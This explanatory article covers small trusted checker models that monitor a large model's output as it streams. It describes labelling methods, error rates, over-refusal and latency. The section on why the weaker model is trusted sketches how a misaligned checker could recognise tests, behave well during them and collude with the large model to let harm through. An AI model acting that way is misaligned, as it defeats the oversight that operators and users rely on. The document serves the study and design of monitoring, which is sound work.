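# Small trusted models checking large untrusted models' output as it is generated

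## What does it mean for a small model to check a large one as it writes?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces an answer in small pieces, one after another. Services usually send each piece to the user immediately, so the user doesn't have to wait for the full answer. A second, much smaller model can read the pieces as they are produced and intervene before the answer is complete. Developers build such checkers to catch instructions for crimes, private data in answers and, when the large model operates a computer, damaging commands.

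The checker can be much smaller than the model it checks. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built checkers with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the trained numbers inside a neural network. By comparison, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion.

### How the text comes out

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 75 words. Other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

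The part of an answer that already exists is the prefix. Given the user's request and the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again; with "all" in place, "the" rises to 0.77. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a request x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

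Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

At each factor there is a gap between the probabilities and the choice of a token, and in that gap another program can act.

The network passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token. These lists are the model's internal activations. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, and each list contains 16,384 numbers, according to the textbook chapter *Transformers*. The model uses the last layer's list for the newest token to compute a score for each of about 128,000 vocabulary entries, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

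A checker can read these activations instead of the text. It does this with a probe, a very small classifier that developers train on a model's internal representations without changing the model (Iyyer, 2024, *Probing / interpretability*). The simplest probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results, so for Llama it would need about 16,000 weights. Running it takes very little extra computation because the large model has already computed the activations. However, a probe requires access to the large model's internals, which a company that rents the model over the internet does not normally have.

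A checker that reads text has to process the whole prefix, which grows with every token. If it is built like a language model, it can avoid rereading the prefix by keeping its own key-value cache, or KV cache, as large models do. In each layer, the network computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. These vectors don't change when new text arrives, so the software stores them and computes only the newest token's vectors at each step. The checker then processes each token once, which makes 300 token readings for an answer of 300 tokens. A checker designed for finished texts, which starts from the beginning at every step, would need 1 + 2 + … + 300, or 45,150. Li and colleagues name this repeated encoding as one of the drawbacks of using ordinary moderation models on unfinished answers. Even with a cache, the number of vector products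 per step grows with the length of the text, because each new token is still processed against all the earlier ones, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) shows.

### Four things a checker can do

The running example is an answer that Li and colleagues quote in shortened form. It first says that poaching is illegal and damages local communities. It then continues, "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and gives a step-by-step guide. Suppose the condemnation takes up the first 60 tokens, about 45 words, and the guide another 240. The first 60 tokens contain nothing objectionable.

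A typical checker scores how harmful the answer looks so far and acts when the score passes a threshold set by the operator. The mildest action is to flag the answer, which means recording an alert while the large model keeps writing. The reader still gets the full answer. Flagging helps later, when a person or a stronger model reviews the case and decides what to do about the system or the user.

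The checker can also stop the output. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the standard formal description, in which the checker labels the token yₜ at step t safe or unsafe, given the request and the prefix. Generation continues if the token is labeled safe and ends if it is labeled unsafe. If the score crosses the threshold at token 75, the reader has already received the condemnation and the beginning of one ominous sentence. The service must then replace the rest of the response. Li and colleagues mention a refusal, a new attempt by the same model and a switch to another model.

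A checker that can rewrite replaces the offending part and keeps the rest. It could replace the sentence that begins with "However" with one about how to report poachers, and the large model would then continue from the edited text. AI safety researchers call this trusted editing when a trusted, weaker model rewrites suspect parts of a stronger model's output. Editing also requires extra computation, because the large model's stored keys and values remain usable only up to the first token that differs, and it has to process everything after that point again. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) describes this rule for caches shared between requests.

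Finally, a checker can steer the large model by changing the next-token probabilities before the software draws a token, so that the harmful sentence becomes unlikely. After "However", it might lower the probability of "for" and raise that of "rangers". Speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large one accepts or rejects, already shows that small models can help choose tokens without slowing the large one down. Steering is delicate because the harm lies in how the sentence would continue, not in the word "for" itself.

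With flagging and stopping, the reader sees only the large model's own words. Rewriting and steering mix in the work of a weaker model, which can make a good answer worse. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time if it leads to a flag, but ruins someone's answer if it leads to a stop. The most drastic response is to take the whole large model out of service. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concludes that even flags raised with very high confidence should generally lead to an audit instead, except perhaps where speed is critical.

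### During the answer or after it

A service could also check the answer only once it is complete, when the poaching guide is easy to classify. But if the service shows the text as it is generated, the reader has the whole guide before anyone can withdraw it. If the service holds the text back until the check is done, every reader of a harmless answer has to wait, as Li and colleagues point out. Showing text before it is checked is a bigger problem with private data, because a telephone number is only a few tokens long and has leaked as soon as it appears on the screen. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks, describes this early exposure as a significant barrier to monitoring streamed text.

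A checker that judges an answer midway can act sooner, but it can't see the tokens that haven't been written yet. *FreoStream* attributes two kinds of error to this: blocking answers that are sensitive but benign, and letting harmful answers through. At token 61 of the example, the prefix ends in "However", and the next words could either introduce the guide or report that patrols have cut poaching by half. Even the most capable checker couldn't be certain which comes next from the text alone.

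One compromise between the two extremes is to check each sentence once it is complete, as *SentGuard* (2026) does. The large model keeps generating during the check, while the service holds the unchecked text in a buffer and releases only sentences that have passed. In the poaching answer, the reader would see the condemnation after a short delay but would never see the sentence that opens the guide.

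Text can harm a human reader as soon as it appears. An agent is a language model whose output a program carries out, for example as commands on a computer. Its commands have no effect until they are executed, so the checker can wait for a complete command before judging it. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accordingly describes the central problem as spending enough effort on consequential actions to notice the harmful ones before the agent takes them. Stopping an agent may not be enough, however. A chatbot is safe once it stops writing, but a self-driving car heading for a wall quickly needs a different action. One option in the paper is to hand control to a safer, less capable agent, with the caveat that the weaker agent may not be able to manage a situation that a stronger one has created.

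### Why the weaker model is the trusted one

In this field, a model is called trusted if developers judge it unlikely to cause harm on purpose, and untrusted if they don't take its good behaviour for granted. The pairing comes from 2023 AI safety research in which weaker trusted models oversaw stronger untrusted ones, according to Redwood Research's *AI Control*.

A small model can be easier to trust than a large one because it is less likely to be capable of hiding deliberate harm. Suppose training has gone wrong and a checker has aims that its developers did not intend. To let harmful output pass without getting caught, it would have to recognise when it is being tested, behave well then, and coordinate with the large model the rest of the time. This would take situational awareness and strategic reasoning, which developers can measure. If a model does badly on such evaluations, they have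 grounds to rule out collusion whatever its aims are. They can't rule it out this way for a strong model that does well on them, because its good behaviour in tests might only show that it recognised the tests. Redwood Research expects trustworthiness to become harder to verify for this reason as models improve. A checker's narrow job also helps, because a model that only returns scores has few ways to affect the world.

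*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers another basis for trust. It proposes using the previous generation of model to judge the new one, on the grounds that developers have already aligned the older model (trained it to do what they intend). The older model is appealing because it is far more capable than a tiny classifier. But an operator who installs a checker because alignment methods might fail cannot simply assume that they worked one generation earlier, and the DeepMind plan acknowledges that the approach does not straightforwardly carry over to that case. It is sounder to trust a checker because it is too limited to scheme, though those same limits also keep it from understanding everything it reads.

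Operators would want the checker to be small even if trust were not an issue, because it has to process everything the large model produces and a larger checker would cost more to run.

### Trusted does not mean accurate

A checker with no bad intentions still makes two kinds of mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful answers it lets through. The invented counts below show both kinds of mistakes for the same checker at two thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a service that produces 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

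| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 198 | 9,702 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 9,880 | 20% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers. The right setting depends on the service. Li and colleagues suggest keeping misses low in a filter for children's content, but accepting more of them in a customer service bot to reduce interruptions. When harm is rare, most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is low. At the lower threshold, the checker wrongly flags only 2% of harmless answers, but two thirds of its flags are wrong.

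Published tests often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the checker flags) into one number, with a maximum of 100. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gathers F1 scores for four widely used safety classifiers of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion, scores 88.9 on the XSTest test set but 42.5 on SafeRLHF. WildGuard, the smallest of the four, has the highest average, 81.4, but its scores range from 64.2 to 94.7. These classifiers read finished answers, which is easier than checking an answer as it is being written.

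So a checker's accuracy depends on the test as well as the checker, and size is a poor guide to it. Some of the spread in F1 scores may not reflect differences in skill, because F1 also depends on how common harmful answers are in the test set. At its lower threshold, the checker in the table scores 48 on the service's 10,000 answers. With the same error rates, it would score 96 on a test set where half the answers are harmful.

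Operators can correct some of a small checker's errors with a cascade, in which the small checker reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. With the threshold at 0.5, the second checker would read 293 answers out of 10,000, less than 3%, and could clear most of the 198 false alarms. This works only if the small checker's scores show uncertainty on the cases it is likely to get wrong. The DeepMind plan therefore calls for a weak judge with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being harmful are harmful. According to the plan, language models report their own uncertainty unreliably. A cascade also can't catch the five harmful answers that scored below 0.5, because the second checker never receives them. That is a reason to set the first threshold low, since a false alarm leads only to a second reading and, if the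 text is waiting in a buffer, a short delay.

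## How can a checker judge text that is not finished?

The simplest checker is a classifier trained on whole answers and run again after every new token, as if each prefix were a finished answer. Li and colleagues found that this works badly. They trained ordinary classifiers of three sizes on complete answers, then tested them on both complete answers and growing prefixes. To fix this, they also built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) from the same base models. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 score for identifying harmful answers and the F1 score for identifying harmless ones.

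| Parameters | Ordinary classifier on whole answers | Ordinary classifier on prefixes | SCM on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The two larger classifiers fail mainly through false alarms. On prefixes, the largest one still catches 98% of the harmful answers, but it also flags 37% of the harmless ones. These classifiers score text from the activations at the last token, which in training always ended an answer, so activations from the middle of a sentence are unfamiliar input. The classifier can also make an error at every token, and a few wrong scores are enough to stop a harmless answer.

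The gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9 and let a checker wait for up to ten harmful tokens before it stopped the answer. The two larger classifiers did best at the most tolerant settings, a threshold of 0.9 and a wait of ten tokens, so a wider search might have found settings with fewer false alarms. A fourth classifier, built on a text-reading model called ModernBERT, dropped only from 96.4 to 93.2.

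Training the checker on prefixes is the obvious fix, but each prefix then needs a correct label, and most datasets have only one label per answer. If developers copy that label onto every prefix, the checker learns from the poaching answer in the previous section that "Poaching is illegal" is harmful text. *Predict, Don't React* points out that even openings such as "I" and "The" would be labeled unsafe whenever the answer later becomes unsafe. Developers have tried creating better labels, replacing labels with forecasts, and using a training rule that tolerates the crude labels.

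### Labelling every token

SCM learns from FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests with answers, 12,837 of them harmful. Li and colleagues took answers from an existing collection and generated more harmful ones with a model that lacked the usual safety training. To label individual tokens, they first had a language model split each answer into sentences and mark the harmful ones. They dropped answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. Within each harmful sentence, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful and all other words harmless. For example, in "for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", they labelled "pursue", "criminal" and "activity" harmful, but not "for" or "who".

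The rule is crude, since the word "activity" is harmless in itself, but it worked better than two more elaborate ways of labeling words. The first compared how probable each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the answer became harmless. A 1.5-billion-parameter checker reached a macro F1 of 89.9 with labels from the first method, 92.8 with the second, and 97.9 with the part-of-speech rule.

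During training, SCM produces two kinds of score. A token scorer gives each token a probability of being harmful, using only the request and the text so far. A second scorer reads the last token and judges the whole answer. Developers remove it after training, but while it is there it pushes the shared network to represent where an answer is heading. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are, with three parts:

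L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first two parts are ordinary cross-entropy. For a score s between 0 and 1, cross-entropy is −ln s if the correct label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − s) if it is "harmless", so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The weights α and β set the balance between the parts. When α was zero, which leaves out the token labels, false alarms were frequent.

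The logic part ties the two scorers together. If the whole answer is harmful, at least one token should be harmful too. With a for the answer score and m for the highest token score, the loss is

L_logic = −ln(1 − a + a × m)

If the answer scorer gives 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the bracket comes to 0.28 and the loss to 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the loss drops to 0.09. Li and colleagues also want a harmless answer to contain no harmful tokens, but this formula hardly enforces that, because an answer score of 0.1 with a token at 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.01. The logic part therefore mostly pushes the checker to flag more. Their results fit this, since without the logic part the 7-billion-parameter SCM caught 92% of harmful answers instead of 97% and raised fewer false alarms. Removing it also lowered macro F1 by 0.9 to 5.4 points, depending on model size.

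With all three parts, SCM nearly matches the whole-answer classifiers at the two smaller sizes and beats the largest. It stops harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%.

These results leave much unproved. Li and colleagues tested whether SCM flagged the right answers but not whether it flagged the right words, so nobody knows how well the heuristic labels match human judgment. The test answers are also a random tenth of the dataset that supplied the training data, with the same sources and labelling rules.

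The make-up of that dataset also allows a shortcut. All but 160 of the harmful answers reply to harmful requests, and SCM's input includes the request. A checker could do well by detecting a harmful request and then checking whether the first few words of the answer are a refusal. It would also stop early, even if it could not recognize harmful content in the answer itself.

SCM scored lower in outside tests. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran the 7-billion-parameter SCM on three other sets of answers and got an average F1 of 74.5 for the harmful class. This is a different measure from macro F1, and the sets are hard. Even a strong classifier that read the whole answers averaged 77.7. The researchers also asked people to mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. SCM tended to flag answers before that point, which is consistent with the shortcut, though Fang and colleagues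 attribute it to SCM reacting to isolated keywords.

One paper questions whether token labels are worth having, because labelling is expensive and subjective and must be redone when the policy changes. Its method takes a classifier trained on whole answers and monitors about 32 features in the classifier's internal activations that tend to be stronger in unsafe text. The method averaged 84.3 on three datasets, against 77.0 for the best checker trained on token labels. But the lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7, and it was behind on BeaverTails. Three datasets are not enough to settle the question either way.

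### Finding where the harm begins

Developers can look for the point at which an answer becomes unsafe instead of judging single words. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a family of safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads finished text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores every token as it arrives. Both use three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial, which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the setting.

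To train the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, its developers cut each bad answer after every token and had several language models continue from each cut. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged the completed texts. If it labeled at least 85% of the texts completed from the same cut unsafe or controversial, that cut became a candidate for the point where the harm begins. The developers chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

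Using continuations alone would put that point too early. When asked to explain poaching, some models will write a guide from almost any opening, so even "Poaching is" could pass the 85% mark. A large language model therefore judges each candidate prefix only on the text already there. The boundary is the first token at which the text fails both tests. That token and everything after it get the label of the whole answer. Everything before it counts as safe, which would include the 60 tokens of condemnation in the poaching answer.

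Qwen3Guard-Stream judges an answer before it is finished, and scores only slightly lower on standard tests than the versions that read the whole answer. Its average F1 on English answers is 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1 at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which is two to three points below those versions. To reduce false alarms, it flags an answer only after classifying two tokens in a row as unsafe.

Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the checker's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of them. This is weaker evidence of good timing than it looks, because the marked sentence is the answer's first sentence in 91% of cases, according to *Predict, Don't React*. A program that flagged every answer at its first token would therefore have scored 91%. The set also contains no harmless answers, so the test could not penalize such a program for false alarms.

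The missing ending does matter for harmless text about sensitive subjects. *FreoStream* gives the example of a checker that blocks "how to overdose" at the last word, although the answer is about preventing overdoses. Across four test sets of this kind, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream had an average over-refusal rate of 28%, compared with 17% for the whole-text version of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter streaming model had a rate of 11%.

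### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A boundary label says whether a prefix is already unsafe. StreamGuard, the checker in *Predict, Don't React*, instead estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. For a request x and a prefix y₁ … yₜ, the quantity it tries to predict is

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = the expected value of H(x, y₁ … yₜ + continuation)

Here H is a safety classifier's score for the completed answer, from 0 to 1, and the expectation runs over the ways in which the answer might plausibly continue. Nobody can list all of those, so the developers sample M continuations and take the average score:

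v̂ₜ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_M) / M

If ten continuations were sampled from the poaching answer at token 61, just after "However", three might become guides and score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The other seven might discuss patrols or the law, with four scoring 0 and three scoring 0.1. These invented scores average 0.30, which is the training target. Of ten more continuations sampled after "for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", eight might score 1.0, one might score 0.7, and one might become a warning and score 0.1. The target would then rise to 0.88. At StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, a checker that had learned these targets would allow the text up to "However" but stop the answer before the first step of the guide. A boundary detector might still wait, because the text contains no instructions yet.

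Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true risk is 0.3 and every continuation scores either 0 or 1, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14. StreamGuard used 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, which lowers the error to about 0.11. Much of this noise should average out over many training examples. The sampling happens only before training, so in use the checker produces its forecast in a single step.

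At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard averages an F1 of 81.9 on six sets of answers, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in its strict mode. It misses 4.9% of the 813 unsafe answers, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It also flags slightly fewer of the harmless answers in XSTest (4.5% against 4.6%), which contains many innocent texts that resemble dangerous ones, so its extra catches do not seem to come simply from flagging more. The timing result, 92.6% on time against 89.9%, deserves less weight because it comes from the same lopsided test and counts any alarm before the end of the marked sentence as on time, however early.

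The checker's error rates depend on how the developers combine the sampled scores. If they use the highest score instead of the average, a single bad continuation is enough to give a prefix a high target, and "However" in the example gets a target of 1.0. The checker then misses only 3.8% of the unsafe answers, but its false alarm rate on XSTest rises to 6.8%. If they use the lowest score, the checker misses 8.6% of the unsafe answers and its false alarm rate is 4.1%.

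The miss rate also depends on which models write the continuations. It was 7.8% with continuations from one small Qwen model alone and 4.6% with those from one small Llama model. A deeper problem is that the forecast describes what those models would write next, not what the large model being supervised would. If the large model is more likely to finish the guide than they are, the score will be too low. Retraining on the large model's continuations would help, but the operator would have to repeat it whenever that model changed.

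A checker that forecasts will also stop some answers that would have turned out fine. A score of 0.6 can mean that four in ten continuations are harmless. Whether it is acceptable to stop the answer at that score depends on what the reader would see if the checker waited.

*FreoStream* uses forecasts to cancel false alarms. When its fast checker flags a token, a second module writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue and reasons about whether to flag it too. The system blocks the answer only if both flag it. This cut the average over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2%. The large model keeps writing while the second module works, so a correct alarm takes effect later.

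### Changing the loss instead of the labels

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), keeps the single label per exchange and changes how training uses it. The checker, a probe on the activations of a Claude model, later became part of a larger safety system.

Their argument starts from two answers with the same harmless opening. Answer A then gives a poaching guide, while answer B describes patrols. Until the answers diverge, the probe receives identical input, so it must give both the same score s. If each answer's label is copied to every position in it, the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the opening is −ln s for A and −ln(1 − s) for B. The sum is smallest at s = 0.5, so training pushes the score toward 0.5 even though the opening is harmless.

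A forecast of 0.5 is correct for the training set, where half of the answers with this opening turn harmful. If harmful answers make up half of the training data but only 1% of real traffic, the checker will greatly overestimate the chance of harm in use.

The remedy is to give the positions in an answer unequal weight. The probe first computes a raw score z, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability, with z = 0 giving 0.5. The weight of position t is

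wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions)

This is a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1. High scores get almost all of the weight. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

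The effect is easier to see if each answer has only four positions, two in the shared opening and two after it. In this example, the probe already gets the endings right, with a probability of 0.95 for A's guide and 0.02 for B's patrols. The table shows the total loss for both answers if the opening scores 0.02, as it should, or 0.5.

| Score of the shared opening | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
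|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Equal weights favor intermediate scores for the opening, while softmax weights favor scoring it as harmless, because low scores there add little to the loss for answer A. Softmax weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If one of B's four positions jumps to 0.95 while the others stay at 0.02, the loss for B is 2.99, compared with 0.76 under equal weights. This suits a checker whose single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

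Cunningham and colleagues also average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens before computing the loss. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, that one token would give a probability of nearly 1 on its own, but the average of −3 gives only 0.05. Harmful text usually runs over many tokens, so averaging doesn't hide it, although it might hide something as short as a telephone number. In use, the probe replaces this window with a running average in which older tokens count for progressively less, so the software stores only one number.

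To find out which change mattered, they trained probes with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. They tested the probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither change let through harmful answers most often. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Averaging over windows of around 16 tokens worked better than no averaging, but very long windows made the results worse again.

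Another possible loss uses the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. This matches how a checker stops an answer, but the training signal reaches only the token with the highest score, which can make learning difficult. A variant starts with ordinary scores and shifts towards the running maximum during training. Softmax weighting with averaging performed better than both.

The ablation is good evidence that the changes help catch harmful answers in one narrow field. It is weaker evidence for the argument about openings, because the test counted an answer as caught if the probe flagged it at any point. The test therefore does not show whether scores on harmless openings fell.

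### Does the alarm come at the right place?

A better test gives the checker two answers to the same request, one that turns harmful partway through and a matching one that stays safe. The checker passes only if it flags the harmful answer and not the safe one. The test built for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety classifier that can also check answers as they appear, has 332 such pairs. The base model passed on 13.9% of them, flagged both answers in 45.8% and flagged neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

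Part of the cause is the shortcut that SCM's training data would also allow. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, harmless answers that the checker would later flag scored 0.59, while other harmless answers scored 0.24. An answer contains almost no content after one token, so the difference must come from the request.

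*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces another test, made up of answers that open safely and then turn unsafe, along with fully safe answers for comparison. Some of the safe openings are long disclaimers like the one about poaching. On this test too, the ranking of checkers depends on who marked where the harm begins. SingProbe, a probe from the same report, scores 98.6 against 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of safe and unsafe answers. But *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports that the language model that marked where the harm begins had also labelled SingProbe's training data. On the 813 answers from the Qwen team, with each checker allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the order reverses, with Qwen3Guard-Stream detecting 84.7% and SingProbe 71.8%.

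*Run One, Get Two* also tests how much it helps to label where the harm starts. Its own checker, ToRA, learned from a teacher model's labels of this kind. It detected 83.6% of the unsafe answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A version trained without those labels detected 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. This was a single training run, so the small difference in detection means little, but the difference in delay is harder to dismiss. If it holds up, one label per answer is enough to teach a checker to recognize harmful answers, and the finer labels let it stop them about 15 words sooner.

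## How often should the checker look, and what is held back meanwhile?

An alarm that comes 20 tokens sooner helps only if the reader would otherwise have seen those tokens. A service can show text as soon as the large model produces it, or hold it in a buffer until the checker has passed it. The operator also chooses how much new text builds up before each check: one token, a fixed number of tokens, a sentence or the whole answer. Unfinished text is hard to judge, so a larger chunk helps the checker. But the reader then waits longer if the text is buffered, or sees more unchecked text if it isn't.

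### What the waiting costs

Suppose the large model writes 50 tokens a second and each check takes 0.1 seconds. A 25-token sentence takes 0.5 seconds to write, so if the service holds each sentence until it passes the check, the first one appears after 0.6 seconds. The large model keeps writing during the check, so it finishes a second sentence of the same length at 1.0 seconds, and the checker passes it at 1.1. Sentences then keep appearing as fast as the large model writes them, with no further delay after the initial 0.6 seconds.

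The table applies the same assumptions to a 400-token answer. The first two time columns are for a service that holds back unchecked text, and the next is for one that shows all text immediately.

| Chunk | Checks | First words appear | Last words appear | Tokens already shown at the first verdict, if nothing is held | Tokens read, if every check starts from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
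| 1 token | 400 | 0.12 s | 40 s | 6 | 80,200 |
| 25-token sentence | 16 | 0.6 s | 8.1 s | 30 | 3,400 |
| 200 tokens | 2 | 4.1 s | 8.1 s | 205 | 600 |
| Whole answer | 1 | 8.1 s | 8.1 s | 400 | 400 |

Checking each sentence and checking once at the end both deliver the last words at 8.1 seconds, but sentence checks let the reader start 7.5 seconds earlier. If the large model stopped to wait for each of the 16 checks, the answer would take 9.6 seconds.

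The first row goes wrong because the checker can't keep up. It keeps up only if checking a chunk takes less time than writing one:

D < n / v

The checker keeps up if D < n/v, where D is the time per check, n the number of tokens in a chunk and v the large model's speed in tokens per second. With a 0.1-second check and 50 tokens a second, chunks must be longer than 5 tokens. At 250 tokens a second, even a 25-token sentence would take only as long to write as to check. If the checker is too slow, it falls further behind with every chunk, and the service has to make the reader wait or show unchecked text. An occasional short sentence causes little delay. "No." takes about 0.04 seconds to write and has to wait for its check, but the checker catches up during the next long sentence.

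A tenth of a second is a cautious estimate for one check. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a classifier built for production use took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. A 60-millisecond call fits easily if the checker has half a second per sentence, but a checker with only 20 milliseconds per token would repeatedly miss its deadline.

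Checkers designed to score every token are faster because they process only the newest one. *Predict, Don't React* compares the speed of one such checker, StreamGuard, with that of the models writing the text. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, the 1-billion-parameter StreamGuard took 3.2 milliseconds per token and the 8-billion-parameter version took 9.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds to write each token, so the StreamGuard of the same size used 97% of that time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 99 milliseconds per token on two chips, and the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard used less than a tenth of that.

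Even a small checker can be too slow. *HaloGuard 2.0* has only 0.8 billion parameters, but a step took 22.2 milliseconds on the same type of chip, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds. Most of the step was the overhead of starting operations on the chip, which the developers expect to reduce. Because so much of the time was overhead, checking 64 answers together took only slightly longer, 23.7 milliseconds. The developers divide this by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is a fair measure of how much hardware each answer uses. But each reader's text still has to wait for the full 23.7-millisecond step, so by the end of a 400-token answer the checker would be 1.5 seconds behind.

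The last column of the table matters for checkers that keep no record of what they have already read. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, timed a simple filter for forbidden word patterns on a text of 16,384 characters. With a check every 64 characters, the filter took 30 milliseconds in total if it saved its place and 97 if it rescanned the text each time. With a check every 512 characters, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because it used a quicker search routine and ran only 32 times. An operator who checks rarely can therefore use a checker that rereads everything. Checking more often also creates more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

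### Sentence by sentence

*SentGuard*, published in June 2026, uses a sentence buffer like the one in the calculation. It cuts the text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so its "sentences" average only about 10 tokens. In the poaching answer, "However," would be a chunk of its own, and the checker would probably release it before seeing what followed.

The checker is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After each chunk, it reads the request and all the output so far, then writes a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe. In the main tests, "uncertain" counted as an alarm.

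Its developers trained it on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 62,000 examples made from 8,900 conversations. Some conversations came from an existing safety dataset. For the others, language models gave both safe and unsafe answers to risky requests. An annotation marks the first sentence that shows harm in each unsafe answer. The developers labelled up to two prefixes that end before that sentence as safe, and up to three that end at or after it, plus the full answer, as unsafe. On the WildGuardTest set, adding these partial answers to the training data raised the share of harmful answers caught within two chunks from 61% to 89%. The comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, so part of the gain may come from the checker flagging more answers in general.

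Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two chunks. It flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, with rates from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on SafeRLHF. On the same sets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores every token, caught an average of 69.6% of harmful answers that early and flagged 9.3% of harmless ones. SentGuard's lead in early detection is large, but this measure too rewards alarms raised before the harm appears, because it counts chunks from the beginning of the answer.

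A check took 36 milliseconds on average. For a typical test answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks alongside generation adds only 36 milliseconds, for the last chunk, at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31 milliseconds to generate, so the checker falls slightly behind and the added delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. The developers calculated these delays from average chunk lengths instead of timing a live service. The figures show how much later the whole answer finishes. At 50 tokens a second, the reader would still wait 240 milliseconds for the first chunk to be generated and checked.

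Stopping early also saves computation. With SentGuard, the large model generated an average of 64 to 451 fewer tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test set.

### Token by token

A fast enough checker can shrink the buffer to a single token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a module with about 16 million parameters to the large model to read its activations. The module is a probe, though a more complex one than a weighted sum.

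Signs of harm can appear in different layers, so for each token the module picks the four layers that look most useful, given the request and the text so far. It combines their activations from the lowest layer to the highest, updates a running summary of the answer and turns the summary into a risk score. The service withholds the token until the score is ready. If the score is above 0.5, the service ends the answer without releasing it.

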